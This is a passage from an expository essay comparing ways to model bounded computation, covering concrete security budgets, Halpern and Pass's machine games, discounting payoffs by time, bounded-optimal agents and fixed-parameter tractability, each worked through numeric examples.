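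A budget of 2^80 steps correctly allows the 2^k · n procedure when k = 10 and excludes it when k = 100. But with k = 100 the procedure takes about 2^110 steps, so a budget of 2^112 would allow it. The right budget depends on its purpose. A cryptographer wants to overestimate the attacker's computing power, but a theorist predicting what an agent will manage to do shouldn't assume she can run 2^112 steps, which would take a supercomputer about 165 million years.

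Fortnow and Santhanam object that a fixed time limit creates an artificial cutoff. If Bob has 100 seconds to factor Alice's number and needs 101, he loses everything, although one more second should hardly matter. Concrete security largely avoids this problem because it gives a chance of success for every running time. For example, someone who tries 1% more keys is 1% more likely to find the right one.

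### Paying for computation

A computation budget also does not penalize steps taken within it. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, instead let payoffs depend on computation. In a machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine to play for her. A complexity function assigns each machine and input a number, which might represent running time, memory or program length. Each player's payoff depends on these numbers as well as on the moves.

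In their opening example, a player sees a random odd number with n binary digits and has to say whether it is prime. She gets $2 if she is right and loses $1,000 if she is wrong, or she can take $1 without answering. Under the standard theory, she should always answer correctly, however long the number is. If she has to pay for computing, she should work out the answer only when that costs less than $1.

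Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once n is large enough. With these payoffs, declining isn't quite the best policy for very long numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer, and among odd numbers with more than about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one in 1,002 is prime. For those numbers, saying "composite" without looking earns more than $1 on average.

A small penalty for using memory can change the outcome of a game. Halpern and Pass use one to obtain cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, which a polynomial-time limit doesn't produce. "Tit for tat" needs no memory in their model, since the machine receives the opponent's last move as an input. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires memory to count the rounds. With their payoffs, defecting in the last of N rounds gains 2 points, which are worth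 2δ^N at the start if each round counts δ times as much as the one before. With 100 rounds and δ = 0.9, the gain is about 0.00005 points, so any larger penalty makes it an equilibrium for both players to play tit for tat. With ten rounds, the penalty would have to be about 0.7 points.

Deducting points for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose a program that randomises loses 2 points and one that always plays the same move loses 1. Whatever the opponent does, some single move earns at least as much on average as any mixture before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching.

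An equilibrium can also fail to exist when randomising carries no penalty for the first 10,000 steps. A program that tosses at most T fair coins gives each move a probability of the form m/2^T, which is never exactly 1/3. The players can get extremely close, for example by tossing two coins, assigning a move to each of three results, and tossing again after the fourth, but this gives only an approximate equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that an exact equilibrium exists under fairly natural conditions if randomising never carries a penalty.

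In the 2^k · n case, suppose each step costs a trillionth of a dollar. With k = 10, the agent pays a ten-thousandth of a cent. With k = 100, she would pay more than $10^21. If solving the problem is worth $1,000 to her, she should run the procedure only when k is at most 39, and if it is worth $1 million, only when k is at most 49. The limit depends on how much the solution is worth to her, as it does for people who rent computing time.

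However, the theorist has to know how heavily to penalise each computation. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any combination of computable strategies in an ordinary game can be made an equilibrium by penalising all other strategies heavily enough. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. This reply works only if one can measure the effort separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They propose a test of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma, in which players are shown how many rounds remain to see whether they cooperate less.

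The players also lose no utility for choosing their machines. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know, from experience or analysis, how much computation every machine uses and how well it does. In the primality game, the best machine for a particular number prints the right answer without computing anything. The penalty for computation matters only because the player must choose a machine before she sees the number.

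### Discounting payoffs by time used

Fortnow and Santhanam penalize time differently, multiplying a player's payoff by (1 − δ)^t if she takes t steps. Economists discount future money the same way. The rate δ depends on both the player's patience and her computer's speed. Suppose Alice and Bob each lose half their remaining payoff every second, and Alice's computer performs 10^6 steps a second while Bob's performs 10^12. Then δ is roughly 10^(−6) for Alice and 10^(−12) for Bob.

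In their version of the factoring game, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. At these rates, Alice's strategy is to name a random number of about 50,000 binary digits. If she needs one step per digit, this reduces her payoff by about 3%. Bob can get 1 by giving up immediately. If he takes more than a second to find the factors, his payoff of 2 shrinks to less than 1, so he should give up unless he has a very fast method.

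To get a general theorem, Fortnow and Santhanam let both rates shrink towards zero, as they would if computers kept getting faster, and set Bob's rate equal to Alice's raised to some fixed power c. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if, in the limit, neither player could gain by switching to another program. If polynomial-time methods can factor nearly all the numbers that Alice can generate quickly, then for large enough c Bob wins in every equilibrium. If Alice can quickly generate numbers that no such method can factor, then there is an equilibrium in which she wins. This solves the original puzzle without forbidding Bob any program, because he can still run trial division but it isn't worth the time it takes.

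Polynomial time appears in the theorem because of the assumed relation between the rates. If the rates were equal, Alice would win as long as factoring took noticeably more than linear time. Fortnow and Santhanam justify this assumption with the thesis that no computer is more than polynomially faster than another, so their result depends on one of the usual arguments for polynomial time. But one could also measure the relation between two players' rates.

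Even if factoring is hard, there is another equilibrium in which Alice names 2 and Bob uses a program that factors any number by trial division, however long it takes. Alice can't gain by naming a longer number, since Bob would still factor it eventually and the delay would hurt only him. Bob is in effect threatening to waste his own time. Fortnow and Santhanam reply that Alice moves first and will naturally choose the equilibrium that is better for her. This is plausible, but they leave a definition of equilibrium that rules out such threats to future work.

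Bob could also carry a table of every number Alice might name, with its factors. He would then need only enough time to read her number. The table would have about 2^50,000 entries, but discounting doesn't account for its size. The theorem excludes this by requiring one program for all discount rates. Bellare and colleagues deal with the same problem directly, by adding the length of the attacker's program to her running time.

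Discounting can create equilibria as well. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins $100, the game has no equilibrium under the standard theory, because either player could always name a larger number. With discounting, it has an equilibrium in which both players take so long to produce enormous numbers that the prize is worth nothing to them.

On Bob's computer, discounting for the time the 2^k · n procedure takes removes less than a millionth of the payoff when k = 10, about half when k = 30, and essentially all of it when k = 100. Unlike a price per step, discounting shrinks a prize of $1,000 and one of $1 million by the same proportion, so it gives the same answer for both. It therefore suits an agent who is in a hurry better than one who is paying for computer time.

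### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian look for the best program instead of the best action. Given a machine M and a set of environments with probabilities, an agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on M would achieve a higher expected value in those environments.

Their example is a computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. A program that searches for the perfect move will lose on time. The memory can hold finitely many programs (2^67,108,864), so at least one must have the best expected result under tournament rules. Some program can therefore always meet the standard, whereas a logical inductor must run in superpolynomial time.

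Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simple cases. Suppose a machine that sorts mail has three methods of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the machine should use the 5-second method. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second method gives an average quality of 0.21, because it often doesn't finish before the letter arrives. Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second one gives 0.25. In their simulations of a more realistic sorter, the best sequence of methods did about 7% better than the best single method at the most productive speed, with no extra computing power.

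The definition of bounded optimality doesn't count the designer's work in finding the program, and searching through 2^67,108,864 chess programs is far harder than anything the programs themselves would do. Which program is optimal also depends on the environments. If the agent will only have to factor one number, the bounded-optimal program prints that number's factors. The standard becomes interesting only when there are too many possible inputs for a table of answers to fit in memory.

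For the 2^k · n procedure, suppose the machine performs 10^9 steps a second and has one second to answer. The best program can finish the procedure when k = 10 but not when k = 100, so in the second case it has to do something else, such as make a quick guess. If k varies, the best program might check k before deciding whether to run the procedure. Bounded optimality handles both cases correctly and also covers what the agent should do when the procedure is too slow.

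Russell and Subramanian worry that the strict definition is too demanding to yield many general results, so they also define an asymptotic form. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if speeding up its machine by some constant factor lets it do at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex environments. On ordinary problems, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, this means the program's running time is within a constant factor of the best possible.

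The asymptotic form allows a single program to handle unknown deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. To match a program built for a known deadline of t seconds, it may have to finish one designed for almost 2t seconds, after spending almost 2t seconds on the earlier ones. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

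But the asymptotic form loses the advantage in the 2^k · n case. If k is fixed at 100, 2^100 is a constant, so the faster machine can be 2^100 times faster. A program that takes 2^100 · n steps then counts as optimal if every correct program must at least read its whole input. Russell and Subramanian do say the definition is of interest only if the constant isn't enormous.

### Smaller exponents and small parameters

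Another option is to use a stricter asymptotic limit, allowing only linear or quadratic time. This excludes n^100 procedures, but it also excludes some traders that the proofs about logical inductors need. It still allows the 2^k · n procedure, which is linear in n for any fixed k, because the problem there is the factor 2^k rather than the exponent of n.

Parameterized complexity theory measures how running time depends on a chosen feature of the input, k, separately from how it depends on the input's size, n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) · n^c steps, where f can be any computable function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k.

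Suppose a manager has 1,000 employees and a list of n pairs who refuse to work together. She wants to know whether she can remove every conflict by leaving at most k people out of a project. This problem is NP-complete when k is part of the input. If k is 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten people she could leave out, but she doesn't have to try them all. At least one person in the first pair on the list has to go, so she tries leaving out one of them, deletes that person's conflicts from the list, and does the same with the first pair that remains. If this fails, she comes back and tries the other person. She can make at most ten choices in a row, each between two people, which gives at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Each combination takes a few passes through the list, so the whole search takes about 2^k · n steps, apart from a modest constant factor.

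Trying every group of k people also takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. Fixed-parameter tractability excludes that method and allows the manager's. It correctly attributes the difficulty to k, the number of people she has to leave out, rather than to the length of the list.

This idea has been influential in cognitive science. The tractable cognition thesis says that the functions human minds compute must be tractable, because brains have limited time and resources. Researchers can use it to rule out psychological theories that would require too much computation. Many take "tractable" to mean polynomial time. Iris van Rooij argues in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that this may be too restrictive and could lead them to reject true theories. She proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead. For instance, if the manager never has to leave out more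 than a few people, a theory that she solves the problem exactly isn't absurd, even though the general problem is NP-complete. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases in which the polynomial version of the thesis fails and van Rooij's version succeeds.

Her proposal is more permissive than the one it replaces. Every polynomial-time problem is also fixed-parameter tractable, including those that take n^100 steps. Every computable problem is too, if the parameter is the length of the input, since f can grow as fast as one likes. The thesis therefore excludes problems only if it requires the parameter to be small in the situations people actually face, and *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) makes this requirement explicit. It adds that deciding whether f is acceptable also takes judgement, and suggests that an algorithm with a factor like 2^k is still effective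 when k is sure to be small. Robertson and Seymour's test for graph minors shows why f matters. It is fixed-parameter tractable, with the size of the forbidden graph as the parameter, but its constant factors are too large for anyone to use it.

The obvious parameter may also not be what makes a task hard. People seem to struggle with higher orders of reasoning about others' beliefs, such as "she thinks that he thinks that I know". *Parameterized complexity of theory of mind reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic* proves that a formal version of this task is PSPACE-complete, but that the order of reasoning is not a source of the difficulty. Keeping the order low is therefore not enough to make the task tractable.

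In the common case, the manager's problem counts as fixed-parameter tractable whether k is 10 or 100. To conclude that she can solve it when k is 10 but not when k is 100, a psychologist has to say how large k can be and still count as "small". With 10^9 steps available and n = 1,000, the largest such k is 19. Calculating this requires a limit on the number of steps, which the asymptotic definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

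### Changing machines and combining procedures

Most of these alternatives depend on details of the machine that polynomial time ignores. Moving from several tapes to one can square a Turing machine's running time. An attack that takes 2^80 steps on one machine could therefore take 2^160 on another, and a computation that costs $1 at a trillionth of a dollar per step could cost $1 trillion. Bellare and colleagues have to fix a model of computation for their figures to be meaningful. Polynomial time allows for both constant-factor speedups and changes that square the running time, while asymptotic bounded optimality allows only for the former.

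The alternatives also make it harder to build on earlier results. If a procedure that takes 2^60 steps calls another such procedure at every step, the total is 2^120, which exceeds a limit of 2^80 even though each procedure alone is well within it. Security proofs have the same problem. Bellare and colleagues study four definitions of security that are equivalent up to polynomial factors, but they show that one of the reductions between them unavoidably loses some security. If such a reduction loses a factor of 2^40, a guarantee of 128 bits under one definition gives only 88 bits under another, and the user may need a longer key. Russell and Subramanian give similar reasons for introducing their asymptotic form. They want results that don't depend on a particular implementation, and they want to analyse programs that use other programs as parts.

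Fixed-parameter tractability does better than the others here. It still holds after a change of machine, because squaring f(k) · n^c gives another expression of the same form. But it holds when procedures are combined only if the parameter stays small. Suppose ten departments could each end their conflicts by leaving out ten people. A program can merge their lists almost instantly, but the merged problem may have k = 100, and the manager's method could then take 2^100 · n steps. A theorist who uses this standard has to check what happens to k whenever one procedure works on the output of another, which is unnecessary with polynomial time because it is closed under such combinations.
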